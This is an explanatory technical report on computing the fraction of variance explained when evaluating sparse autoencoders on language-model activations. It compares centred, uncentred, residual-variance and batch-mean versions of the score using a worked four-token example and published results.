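# How the fraction of variance explained is computed when sparse autoencoders are evaluated

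## What variance explained measures and the reference formula

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, most often a language model. At every layer, the larger network represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector, or activation for short. The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret. An SAE approximates the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise.

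The rewriting loses information, and "variance explained" is a standard score for how much remains. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) name it as one of the two main measures researchers use to judge SAEs. The other is the damage to the language model when a single learned feature is removed. Several formulas go by the name "variance explained", and they can assign quite different scores to the same SAE, so a score of 80% is ambiguous on its own. The simplest formula divides the SAE's squared error by the variance of the activations, once for the whole sample.

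### Activation, reconstruction and sparsity

Let x be the activation for one token, a vector with d coordinates. In the standard design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues describe it in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, the network computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dh + b′

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The coordinates of h are called latents. The vector h has many more coordinates than x, but most of them are zero on any given token. A latent is active on a token when its value there is not zero. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space. Together, the columns form the SAE's dictionary, though people also call the whole trained SAE a dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a fixed vector b′. The error is e = x − x̂.

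Training has to balance accurate reconstruction with sparsity. In the basic version, the loss is |x − x̂|², the squared length of the error, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values, which pushes most latents to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead used TopK, a design without the penalty that keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define as the average number of nonzero latents per token. For a TopK SAE, L0 is k.

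A reconstruction score means little without L0. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d, because with that many active directions there is no need to select among them. Dictionary size also matters. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly with a single active latent but gives no insight into the network. Variance explained measures only how well the activations are reconstructed. A separate score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x.

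### Why the raw squared error is hard to read

The most direct measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error (MSE), the average over tokens of the squared length of e. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, has four tokens with two coordinates each. The mean of the four activations is (4, 3), and the reconstructions come from an imaginary SAE called Dictionary A.

| Token | Activation x | Reconstruction x̂ | Error e | Squared length of e | Squared distance of x from the mean |
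|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 3) | (8, 3) | (2, 0) | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (0, −1) | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | | | 10 | 50 |

The squared errors sum to 10, so the MSE of Dictionary A is 10/4 = 2.5. That number alone doesn't show whether the reconstruction is good. Suppose a second network has the same activations and its SAE makes the same errors, but all of them are ten times as large. The second SAE's MSE is 250, although it is exactly as good as the first.

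Real activations differ in scale between layers and between models. *FineScope* (Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a method for picking training data with the help of SAEs, has to train SAEs on several layers of a model, so it uses a variance-scaled error in place of the raw one. The scaling makes errors comparable across layers and lets the other terms of the loss keep the same weights from one layer to the next. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cites scale as its reason for choosing explained variance as its main measure of reconstruction. Its activations had their mean removed but kept their original spread, so a squared error would have depended on their scale. It reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on held-out images.

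A second difficulty is that papers average the squared error over different things. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the MSE as the expected squared length of the error, which sums over coordinates and averages only over tokens. In *Representation Learning for Time-Domain High-Energy Astrophysics* (2024), which applies sparse autoencoders to X-ray data, the MSE also averages over the coordinates of the input. Dictionary A has an MSE of 2.5 by the first definition and 1.25 by the second. The two differ by a factor of d, the number of coordinates, which is 2 here but 768 for GPT-2 small, a language model often used in SAE research. Two papers can therefore report MSEs hundreds of times apart for equally good SAEs. Below, MSE means the summed version.

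### Dividing by the total variance

Both difficulties go away once the MSE has something on the same scale to stand against. A natural yardstick is the error of a predictor that ignores the token altogether and outputs the same vector c every time. Some choices of c are better than others, and a short calculation finds the best one. Write μ for the mean activation and split the distance from x to c at μ:

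|x − c|² = |x − μ|² + 2(x − μ)·(μ − c) + |μ − c|²

Now average over all tokens, writing E for the average. The middle term vanishes, because x − μ averages to zero, and what remains is

E|x − c|² = E|x − μ|² + |μ − c|²

The first term on the right does not depend on c. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when c = μ. So the best constant prediction is the mean, and its error is the total variance, V = E|x − μ|². This is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, which equals the sum of the variances of the coordinates. In the example, V = 50/4 = 12.5, with 12 from the first coordinate and 0.5 from the second.

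The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's error divided by this yardstick:

FVU = MSE / V = E|x − x̂|² / E|x − μ|²

The fraction of variance explained is FVE = 1 − FVU. Both averages in the FVU run over the same tokens, so the number of tokens cancels, leaving a ratio of sums. Dictionary A has an FVU of 10/50 = 0.20 and an FVE of 0.80. This form of FVU is called the pooled centred FVU. It is pooled because it sums the errors of all tokens before dividing, and centred because the denominator measures distance from the mean.

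In the network with activations ten times as large, the MSE is 250 and the total variance is 1,250, so the FVU is again 0.20. The FVU is also the same whether one sums or averages over coordinates, provided that the numerator and denominator follow the same convention. If they don't, the result is badly wrong but still looks plausible. Dividing an MSE averaged over coordinates by a summed variance would give Dictionary A an FVU of 1.25/12.5 = 0.10, and the same mistake on GPT-2 small would make the FVU 768 times too small. A smaller error arises when software computes the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This changes the FVU from 0.20 to 0.15 with four tokens, but the effect is negligible with the roughly 247,000 activations in the experiments of Engels and colleagues.

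Setting c = 0 in the calculation above gives an identity that links the total variance to the sheer size of the activations:

E|x|² = |μ|² + V

The average squared length of the activations is the sum of a part from the offset that all tokens share and a part from the differences among tokens. In the example, the squared lengths 109, 20, 8 and 13 average 37.5, of which 25 comes from the mean and 12.5 from the variance. Only the variance, 12.5, enters the denominator of the pooled centred FVU.

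The identity also shows why rescaling the activations beforehand isn't enough to turn MSE into a fraction of variance. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1 before it reaches the SAE. The average squared length is then 1, but the total variance is 1 − |μ|², which can be much smaller when the activations share a large offset. This scaling makes MSE comparable between layers. Gao and colleagues also divide every MSE they report by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so their "normalized MSE" is an FVU.

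### Reading the ratio

An FVU of 0 means that the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. An FVU of 1 means that its squared error is as large as that of always predicting the mean. If no latent is ever active and the fixed vector b′ equals μ, L0 is 0, every reconstruction is the mean, and the FVU is exactly 1. Any reduction below 1 therefore comes from the latents improving on this constant prediction.

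The FVU can also exceed 1, which makes the FVE negative even though it is called a fraction. The term comes from linear regression, where a model with a constant term cannot do worse than the mean on the data it was fitted to, because the fit could have predicted the mean. An SAE has no such guarantee, especially on activations unlike those in its training data. Two one-coordinate examples in the documentation of *r2_score*, a function in the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, show the difference. For the true values 1, 2, 3, predicting 2 every time gives a score of 0, which is an FVU of 1. Predicting 3, 2, 1 gives a score of −3, because the squared errors are 4, 0 and 4 and the squared distances from the mean are 1, 0 and 1, so the FVU is 8/2 = 4.

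Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured FVU values both below and above 1 in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They define the FVU as the MSE, with squared errors summed over coordinates, divided by the total variance around the sample mean, and they interpret values of 0, 1 and above 1 as this report does. They trained an SAE on image vectors from the original CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared vector space. They then applied the SAE unchanged to versions of CLIP that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task.

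The same SAE had an FVU of 0.22 on the original model and 1.28 (an FVE of −0.28) after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models gave an FVU of 0.65, and fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the image vectors gave 0.23. FVU therefore depends on the activations as well as the SAE. The formula as written also uses the mean and total variance of each model's own vectors, so the rise from 0.22 to 1.28 reflects any change in the spread of the vectors as well as the SAE's larger errors.

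Under the formula Morelli and colleagues use, an FVU above 1 means that a dictionary does worse than always predicting the mean. Their main text instead describes it as worse than a zero-vector baseline. By the identity above, always predicting zero has a squared error of |μ|² + V, so its FVU is 1 + |μ|²/V, which is above 1 unless the mean is zero. A dictionary with an FVU of 1.28 is therefore worse than predicting zero only if |μ|² is less than 0.28 times the total variance, which can't be determined from the FVU alone. The zero-vector description may come from the SAE in their equations, which has no fixed vector b′ and outputs zero when no latent is active.

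### R squared for vectors

The FVE is R², the coefficient of determination from regression, usually defined as 1 − (squared error)/(squared distance from the mean). This definition is sufficient for a single output, but an activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, each with its own R², so one must decide how to combine them.

The pooled centred formula already contains an answer. Let Mⱼ be the mean squared error in coordinate j and Vⱼ the variance of that coordinate. Then

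FVU = ΣMⱼ / ΣVⱼ = Σ (Vⱼ/V) · (Mⱼ/Vⱼ)

The last factor is the FVU of coordinate j alone, so the pooled figure is an average of the coordinates' FVUs, each weighted by its coordinate's share of the total variance, Vⱼ/V. In the four-token example, the first coordinate has 96% of the weight and the second has 4%.

In scikit-learn, the setting "variance_weighted" gives this version of R² and reproduces Dictionary A's 0.80. The default setting, "uniform_average", weights all coordinates equally and generally gives a different number. Engels and colleagues, who write the FVU as 1 − R², likewise report the average R² across dimensions when a prediction is a vector. The true activations go first and the reconstructions second, because the function computes the mean and variance from the first argument.

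The same documentation distinguishes R² from the "explained variance score" and states that the two are equal when the errors average to zero. The explained variance score uses the variance of the errors instead of their mean square, so it ignores any constant part of the error. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines explained variance this way. Dictionary A's errors average (1, 0) on this data set, so its two scores differ.

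The decomposition holds for any set of perpendicular axes, because rotating the activations and the reconstructions together changes no distances. Delisle and Tan use the same formula with the mean of the training data and apply it along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In many language models, this direction carries a huge share of the variance, and therefore of the weight in the score, because of "massive activations", which are extremely large values at a few coordinates and token positions.

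In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, the first principal component holds about 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained there explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. These figures are compatible because the other directions hold only about 0.1% of the total, and a third of that is less than 0.04%. The pooled FVE measures how much of the total squared spread an SAE recovers, so a direction that holds most of the spread largely determines the score. The toy data set has a mild form of this imbalance, since the token (10, 3) alone accounts for 36 of the 50 units of squared distance.

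### Choices that can move the 0.80

The same four activations and reconstructions can give a value other than 0.80, without any arithmetic mistake, if the calculation is set up differently. One could change the baseline and compare Dictionary A with a predictor that always outputs zero. One could also change the sample, for instance by leaving out the outlying token (10, 3), or keep the sample but subtract a mean computed from different data. Delisle and Tan use the mean of the training data, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues compute a new mean for each training batch. Finally, the pooled formula adds everything up before dividing once, but one could instead compute a ratio for each token or each coordinate and average the ratios.

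## Comparing with the mean or with zero

The pooled centred FVU divides the MSE by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Dividing by the error of always predicting zero is just as easy. That error is the average squared length of the activations, E|x|², and the resulting score is the uncentred FVU:

uncentred FVU = E|x − x̂|² / E|x|²

Some researchers use this version on purpose, and others use it by accident because they leave out one subtraction in their code. In the numerator, researchers can similarly subtract the mean error before squaring or leave it in.

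### Converting between the two baselines

The two versions have the same numerator, so only their denominators matter, and the identity E|x|² = |μ|² + V connects those. Let m be the mean's share of the average squared length:

m = |μ|² / E|x|²

The total variance is then V = (1 − m) · E|x|², and so

uncentred FVU = (1 − m) · centred FVU

The share m lies between 0 and 1, so the uncentred FVU is never larger than the centred FVU. The share is 0 when the activations average to zero, and close to 1 when their mean is much larger than the differences among them.

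In the four-token example, |μ|² is 25 and the average squared length is 37.5, so m = 2/3. Dictionary A's FVU drops from 0.20 to 0.067 and its FVE rises from 0.80 to 0.933, although the reconstructions are the same. The conversion for explained fractions shows where the extra credit comes from:

uncentred FVE = m + (1 − m) · centred FVE

The first term, m, is the score for always predicting the mean. On the four tokens, predicting (4, 3) every time scores 0.667, so the latents can add at most 0.333. An uncentred FVE below m means that the dictionary does worse than the mean, even if the value looks high.

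Converting an uncentred score to a centred one requires m, and the result is very sensitive to m when m is large. An uncentred FVE of 0.95 corresponds to a centred FVE of 0.944 if m is 0.1, 0.90 if m is 0.5, and 0.50 if m is 0.9.

On one fixed sample of activations, m is the same for every dictionary, so the uncentred score ranks dictionaries in the same order as the centred one. If one dictionary leaves half as much unexplained as another on one scale, it also does on the other. But the gaps between FVEs are smaller on the uncentred scale. If a second dictionary had a centred FVE of 0.70 on the four tokens, it would score 10 percentage points below Dictionary A on the centred scale and 3.3 points below it on the uncentred one.

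Comparisons across layers are less reliable because each layer has its own m. For example, if an SAE on one layer has a centred FVE of 0.80 and m is 0.1, and an SAE on another layer has a centred FVE of 0.70 and m is 0.6, their uncentred FVEs are 0.82 and 0.88, so the order reverses. The same can happen between two language models, or between two text samples run through one model.

### The mean's share in Pythia-70M

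Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, published logs with both scores for the same reconstructions. While comparing SAEs with a simpler method, he first left out the mean by mistake, then repeated the calculation with the mean subtracted. The activations come from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model with 512 coordinates per activation.

The simpler method was K-means clustering, which sorts the activations into a chosen number of groups and reconstructs each activation as the centre of its group. It is roughly equivalent to an SAE with one active latent per token. The table's two FVE columns are Heimersheim's. The last two columns follow from them, since m is 1 minus the ratio of the uncentred FVU to the centred FVU.

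| Layer | Clusters | Uncentred FVE | Centred FVE | Ratio of FVUs | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.8887 | 0.8568 | 0.1113 / 0.1432 = 0.777 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.9020 | 0.8740 | 0.0980 / 0.1260 = 0.778 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.8044 | 0.7197 | 0.1956 / 0.2803 = 0.698 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.8261 | 0.7509 | 0.1739 / 0.2491 = 0.698 | 0.302 |

The share m is a property of the activations, so at a given layer it should be the same for any number of clusters, and it is, up to rounding. For example, using m from the 4,096-cluster run on layer 4, the predicted centred FVE for 16,384 clusters is 0.7508, and the logged value is 0.7509.

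The logs also include a hybrid method that first reconstructs the activations along their main directions of variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and then clusters what is left. With 200 PCA directions and 3,896 clusters, the implied m is again 0.22 on layer 3 and 0.30 on layer 4. This agreement across methods is good evidence that the correction changed only the baseline. If it had also changed how the errors of different tokens combine, the ratio would probably have differed between methods.

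The check is unreliable when a reconstruction is almost perfect, because the FVUs are then too small to divide accurately after rounding to four decimals. With 500 PCA directions on layer 3, the logged scores of 0.9999 and 0.9998 give FVUs of 0.0001 and 0.0002, which would imply an m of 0.5.

Heimersheim thought that the numbers had not changed much, and put the difference at 3–8%. That is fair for the FVE, but the FVU, the fraction that the clusters fail to explain, changes more. The centred FVU is 29% higher than the uncentred FVU on layer 3 and 43% higher on layer 4. The uncentred scores also understate the difference between the two layers. With 4,096 clusters, layer 4 scores 13.7 points lower than layer 3 on the centred scale but 8.4 points lower on the uncentred scale, because predicting the mean gives a higher uncentred score on layer 4.

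Comparing an uncentred FVE with a centred one does the most harm, because it can reverse the ranking of two methods. On layer 4, the hybrid with 20 PCA directions and 4,076 clusters is clearly ahead of plain K-means on either scale, by 0.8460 to 0.8044 uncentred and by 0.7794 to 0.7197 centred. But comparing the hybrid's centred FVE (0.7794) with the uncentred FVE of K-means (0.8044) makes K-means look better.

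### What "normalized MSE" can mean

A normalized MSE is an MSE divided by another quantity. Gao and colleagues' version is a centred FVU. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) follows them in evaluating its large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. The paper defines FVU as the reconstruction loss divided by the loss from always predicting the dataset mean, and also calls this "normalized loss".

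People also normalize the activations themselves, and an MSE computed on normalized activations is easily called "normalized MSE" too. Gemma Scope also normalizes activations during training, dividing all those at a given place in the network by one fixed number s, chosen so that the scaled activations have an average squared length of 1. Activation lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so without the scaling, a sparsity penalty that suits one layer would be far too strong or too weak at another.

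Dividing by s requires s² = E|x|². Every error shrinks by the same factor as the activations, so the MSE on the scaled activations is

E|x/s − x̂/s|² = E|x − x̂|² / E|x|²

which is the uncentred FVU of the original activations. The reconstruction term in the training loss is thus an uncentred FVU, while the FVU that Lieberum and colleagues report for the finished SAE is centred. At a layer where m is 0.30, a reconstruction term of 0.07 on the evaluation data would correspond to a reported FVU of 0.10.

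Lieberum and colleagues compare their scaling to that of Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, who scale activations so that their average length is √d. An MSE averaged over coordinates is then close to the uncentred FVU. The two are equal if all activations have the same length. Otherwise, the average squared length is greater than d, so the MSE is somewhat higher.

Other procedures scale each activation separately. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a normalized MSE of 0.129 on "centered and unit-normalized" activations as evidence that the SAE preserves most of the variance. If each activation has length 1 and the MSE is summed over coordinates, 0.129 is an uncentred FVU. It would also be the centred FVU if the scaled activations averaged to zero, which centring before scaling does not guarantee.

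The four tokens show why. Subtracting their mean leaves (6, 0), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 0), which average to zero. Scaling each to length 1 shrinks the first much more than the others, so it no longer balances the other three. The scaled vectors average about (−0.45, 0), which makes m 0.20. With that m, an uncentred FVU of 0.129 would correspond to a centred FVU of 0.161.

The word "centred" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which uses SAEs to study models that control robots, trains on a "normalized reconstruction loss". The procedure first subtracts a learned vector, the same for all tokens, from each activation. It then subtracts the average of the resulting coordinates from each coordinate and scales the vector to length 1. Subtracting the average centres each activation on its own average coordinate, so it does not remove an offset that differs between coordinates.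 How much of the offset shared by all tokens remains depends mainly on the learned vector's value after training.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* avoids most of this ambiguity because it subtracts the training mean from the activations, without changing their spread. Predicting zero is then the same as predicting the mean on the training data, and nearly the same on similar new data.

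Gao and colleagues use two kinds of normalization in one training run. They scale the main reconstruction loss by a constant computed once, at the start of training. A second loss trains latents that no longer activate, so that they reconstruct the remaining error. Gao and colleagues normalize this second loss separately for each token because the size of that error changes during training. To interpret any normalized MSE, readers need to know which prediction would score exactly 1.

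### Subtracting the mean error

The identity that separates the mean from the variance applies to errors as well as to activations. Write ē for the mean error, the average of e over all tokens. Then

E|e|² = E|e − ē|² + |ē|²

The left side is the MSE. The first term on the right is the variance of the errors, and the second is the squared length of the mean error. Dividing only the first term by the total variance gives the residual-variance FVU.

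Dictionary A's errors average (1, 0), so its MSE of 2.5 consists of a variance of 1.5 and a constant part of 1. The residual-variance FVU is 1.5/12.5 = 0.12, so the FVE is 0.88 instead of 0.80.

Adding (1, 0) to every reconstruction would remove the mean error and reduce the MSE more than adding any other constant. The residual-variance FVE of 0.88 is therefore the ordinary centred FVE that the dictionary would have if its fixed vector b′ were reset to the best value for this sample. The table compares the three scores for Dictionary A, the corrected version and two constant predictions.

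| Prediction | MSE | Centred FVE | Uncentred FVE | Residual-variance FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.933 | 0.88 |
| Dictionary A plus (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.960 | 0.88 |
| Always (4, 3), the mean | 12.5 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Always (0, 0) | 37.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Any constant prediction has a residual-variance FVE of 0, however far it is from the data. A dictionary that reproduced every activation exactly, except for adding 1,000 to the same coordinate each time, would still have a perfect score of 1.

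The r2_score and explained_variance_score functions in scikit-learn differ in the same way. With the "variance_weighted" setting, they give Dictionary A 0.80 and 0.88 respectively. The documentation of scikit-fda's *skfda.misc.scoring.explained_variance_score*, a function for curve data, gives the formula for the explained variance score as 1 − Var(y − ŷ)/Var(y), where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction.

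The scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* gives an example in which the true values are 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and the predictions are 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The explained variance score is 0.957. R² is lower, at 0.949, because it also counts the predictions being 0.25 too high on average. The documentation recommends R² in most cases.

The names can be confusing because "variance explained" sounds more like explained_variance_score than r2_score. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Heimersheim writes out the pooled centred formula and calls it the sensible one. He describes its numerator as the variance of the residuals, or errors, but the numerator in the formula is the mean squared error.

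### When the decoder bias removes the difference

For many SAEs, the two numerators are almost equal on data like the training data because the reconstruction, Dh + b′, includes a fixed vector b′. For given latents and a given dictionary, b′ has to be the best constant prediction of x − Dh, which is its average. The mean error, which is the average of x − Dh − b′, is then zero. A penalty on the latents does not change this, because it does not depend on b′. Linear regression with an intercept has the same property, which is why statistics courses can treat the mean squared residual and the variance of the residuals as one quantity.

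K-means errors also cancel within each cluster, because each cluster centre is the average of the training activations in that cluster. A later version of Heimersheim's code fits the clusters on 100,000 tokens and evaluates them on 100,000 others, where the errors cancel only approximately. In a variant that works more like an SAE, the code scales the centres to length 1 and multiplies the chosen one by a number computed from the activation, so the errors need not cancel.

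The argument for SAEs holds only if b′ is fully trained on a loss that weights all tokens equally. Gao and colleagues scale their main loss by a single constant, which does not change where its minimum is. If each token's error were divided by a different number, training would bring a weighted average of the errors to zero, but the plain average could still be nonzero.

It also matters whether b′ has a second job. In Gemma Scope, the SAE subtracts b′ from the activation before encoding it, so during training any change to b′ changes the latents too. But the encoder has a bias b of its own, and

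W(x − b′) + b = Wx + (b − Wb′)

so a change in b can undo whatever b′ does to the encoder. With both vectors free, b′ is in effect still free to remove the mean error, and a fully trained SAE of this kind has none on its training data. Lieberum and colleagues use the same equation after training, to fold the subtraction into the encoder.

Without a separate encoder bias, b′ has to suit both the encoder and the decoder. The best value of b′ may then leave a constant error if removing it would make the latents worse. The SAE in *Beyond Task Success* is even more constrained. Its learned vector only shifts the input, the encoder adds no bias, and the decoder adds no constant to the normalized reconstruction, so no parameter can directly correct a constant error.

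The centred and uncentred FVE can differ widely when researchers apply an SAE to new data. Suppose that the second coordinate of all four activations rises by 2, and that Dictionary A's latents respond only to the first coordinate. The reconstructions do not change, and their second coordinate is always 3. The MSE rises from 2.5 to 6.5 while the total variance remains 12.5, so the centred FVE falls from 0.80 to 0.48. The residual-variance FVE is still 0.88, because the added error is the same for every token. The uncentred FVE drops only to 0.879, because the larger offset also increases its denominator.

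Lieberum and colleagues tested transfer by using SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on activations from its chat-tuned version. The chat model predicted text almost as well with these reconstructions as with those of SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but the FVU was less favourable. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific features that the base SAEs fail to reconstruct but that matter little for predicting the next token. A constant shift between the two models' activations could also contribute, and computing the residual-variance FVU alongside the ordinary one would show how much.

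### The dispute over R² without an intercept

Variance measures spread around the mean, so "variance explained" suggests the centred score. The uncentred score is more accurately called a fraction of squared length. But statistical software has long reported both as R², and statisticians have long disagreed about which is right.

The disagreement is about regression lines without an intercept, which must pass through the origin. Such a line can be appropriate, for example for sugar cane harvests, which must be zero when the cultivated area is zero (Eisenhauer, 2003, *Regression through the Origin*). R Core Team's *Summarizing Linear Model Fits* defines R² in the statistics language R as the "fraction of variance explained by the model", which is automatically computed relative to the mean if the model has an intercept and relative to zero otherwise.

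Ripley (2002), in *R-squared in lm*, explains that R² compares a model with a minimal version of itself. Including an intercept means treating the zero point of the scale as arbitrary, so the minimal version predicts a constant. Leaving the intercept out amounts to claiming that "0 is special on the y scale", so the minimal version predicts zero.

The rule is coherent, but it makes scores jump when the baseline switches. The chemical engineer Patrick Barrie raised the problem using data on the speeds and stopping distances of cars. A line with an intercept has an R² of 0.651. The best line through the origin fits less well, and in *Query on R-squared correlation coefficient for linear regression through origin*, Barrie calculated its R² relative to the mean as 0.602. He also quoted R's output for the same line, which was 0.896. The conversion formula gives m = 0.74 for these data, so most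 of the apparent improvement comes from crediting the line for the mean.

Programs can also report different R² values for the same line. Eisenhauer predicted the heights of birds' eggs from their widths without an intercept, and Excel and SPSS gave the same equation but R² values of 0.9816 and 0.996, respectively. With an intercept, both gave 0.984. A reader of the SPSS output could therefore conclude that removing the intercept improved the fit, although the typical size of the errors grew from 2.123 to 2.251. SPSS prints a warning not to compare the two kinds of R². According to Microsoft's *Changes to internal calculations of linear trendlines in a chart*, Excel's charts switched from the mean to the zero baseline for trendlines through zero in May 2020, so the same workbook can show different R² values in different versions of Excel.

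Eisenhauer gives the mathematical argument for comparing with zero. When a regression has an intercept, the total squared distance from the mean splits exactly into an explained and an unexplained part. This split generally fails when the regression is forced through the origin, because a cross term between the errors and the predictions remains, and R² relative to the mean can be negative. If distances are measured from zero instead, the cross term vanishes and R² cannot be negative.

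This argument is weak for SAEs because the cross term, which vanishes for a least-squares line through the origin, need not vanish for an SAE. Dictionary A's reconstructions have an average squared length of 27, and adding the MSE of 2.5 gives 29.5, well below the activations' 37.5. Excel's current formula for lines through zero, which divides the squared predictions by the squared true values, would give Dictionary A 0.72 instead of 0.933. For an SAE, a negative R² means that the reconstruction has a larger squared error than the mean would, though Eisenhauer also calls negative values uninterpretable.

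Tarald Kvålseth compared eight definitions of R² in a 1985 paper, "Cautionary Note about R²", and proposed a ninth. According to *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, the guide to kvr2, an R package based on the paper, he generally preferred the version relative to the mean because it can be clearly interpreted as a reduction in error. In his example with six data points, a line through the origin has an R² of 0.978 relative to the mean and 0.996 relative to zero.

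A more extreme example in the guide has ten values between 140 and 180 that fall as x increases, while a line through the origin slopes upward. The line's R² is 0.93 relative to zero and −8.2 relative to the mean. The mean accounts for 99% of the average squared value, so even a bad model can have a high R² relative to zero.

### Which baseline suits an SAE

Predicting zero has a clear meaning when an SAE reconstructs the output of one attention or MLP layer in a language model. These two kinds of layer alternate in the network, and each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so predicting zero means deleting that layer's contribution. The uncentred FVU then measures the error as a fraction of everything the layer adds, including the part that is the same for every token.

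In the residual stream itself, an all-zero activation would mean that the output of every earlier layer had been lost, which does not happen in normal use. Zero still matters to the computation because Gemma 2 rescales activations with RMSNorm, which divides each one by its typical coordinate size, measured from zero. The common offset affects that size and therefore everything computed afterwards, so an SAE that lost the offset could seriously harm the model's predictions.

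The centred FVU already reflects such damage. It gives no credit for reproducing the offset, but the MSE in its numerator includes the squared length of the mean error, so missing the offset is fully penalised. The residual-variance FVU leaves this error out. Another advantage of the centred score is that it does not depend on the choice of origin. Adding (100, 0) to all four activations and to Dictionary A's reconstructions would leave every error unchanged. The centred FVE would stay at 0.80, but the uncentred FVE would rise to 0.9998.

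For the standard SAE, Ripley's rule also gives the mean as the baseline. The vector b′ acts as the intercept. It can store the offset without any active latents, so the minimal version of the SAE predicts a constant. Crediting that constant to the latents would overstate their contribution.

Under the rule, the baseline is zero for an SAE without b′, like the one in the equations of Morelli and colleagues. Its latents have to reproduce the offset on every token, which uses up part of its L0, so one can argue that the FVE should count this part of the reconstruction. But comparing it with standard SAEs requires the same baseline for both, for the same reason that SPSS prints its warning. Always predicting zero gives an FVE of −m/(1 − m) relative to the mean. If their latents never activated, an SAE without b′ would score −0.43 on Heimersheim's layer 4 activations, and one with b′ set to the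 mean would score 0.

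## Which activations count and whose mean is subtracted

Using the mean as the baseline still requires choosing which activations to average. Evaluation code usually processes activations in batches, and the simplest program subtracts each batch's mean instead of the mean of the whole sample. The choice of sample also matters, because a few unusual tokens can account for most of the variance. Some SAEs reconstruct a transformed version of the activation, which has a different variance from the original.

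### Batch means and the dataset mean

The total variance splits into a part within batches and a part between them. Let μₖ be the mean of batch k. The average squared distance of that batch's tokens from the dataset mean μ equals their average squared distance from μₖ plus |μₖ − μ|². If all batches have the same size, averaging over them gives

V = V_within + V_between

V_within is the average squared distance of the tokens from their batch's mean, and V_between is the average squared distance of the batch means from the dataset mean. A program that subtracts batch means divides by V_within alone, so for the same errors, the FVE it computes is never higher than the FVE computed with the dataset mean.

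Suppose a program puts tokens 1 and 4 of the four-token example in one batch and tokens 2 and 3 in another. The batch means are (6, 3) and (2, 3). The squared distances from these means are 16 and 16 in the first batch and 1 and 1 in the second. They sum to 34 instead of the original 50, because they exclude the 16 that comes from the difference between the batch means. Dictionary A's squared errors still sum to 10, so its FVU is 10/34 = 0.294 and its FVE falls from 0.80 to 0.706. The FVE falls this way even if the program sums over both batches before dividing. Averaging a separate ratio for each batch would give a third value.

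Large batches of independent tokens lose much less. The mean of B independent tokens has variance V/B around μ, so on average

V_within = (1 − 1/B) · V

With B = 4,096, the batch version loses 0.02% of the variance, and an FVE of 0.80 becomes 0.79995. With B = 32 it loses 3.1%, and the FVE becomes 0.794. (The formula assumes that the batches come from a much larger sample. Splitting just four tokens into pairs loses a third of the variance on average, not half.)

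Tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a topic, a language and a style. Let ρ be the average of (x − μ)·(x′ − μ) over pairs of different tokens in the same batch, divided by V. It is 0 for independent tokens and 1 if all activations in a batch are identical. The formula then becomes

V_within = (1 − ρ) · (1 − 1/B) · V

A larger batch reduces only the loss due to 1/B. The table shows what happens to an SAE with an FVE of 0.80 relative to the dataset mean.

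| Batch size B | ρ | Share of variance left | FVE with batch means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 0.9998 | 0.800 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.969 | 0.794 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.778 |
| 4,096 | 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 0.678 | 0.705 |

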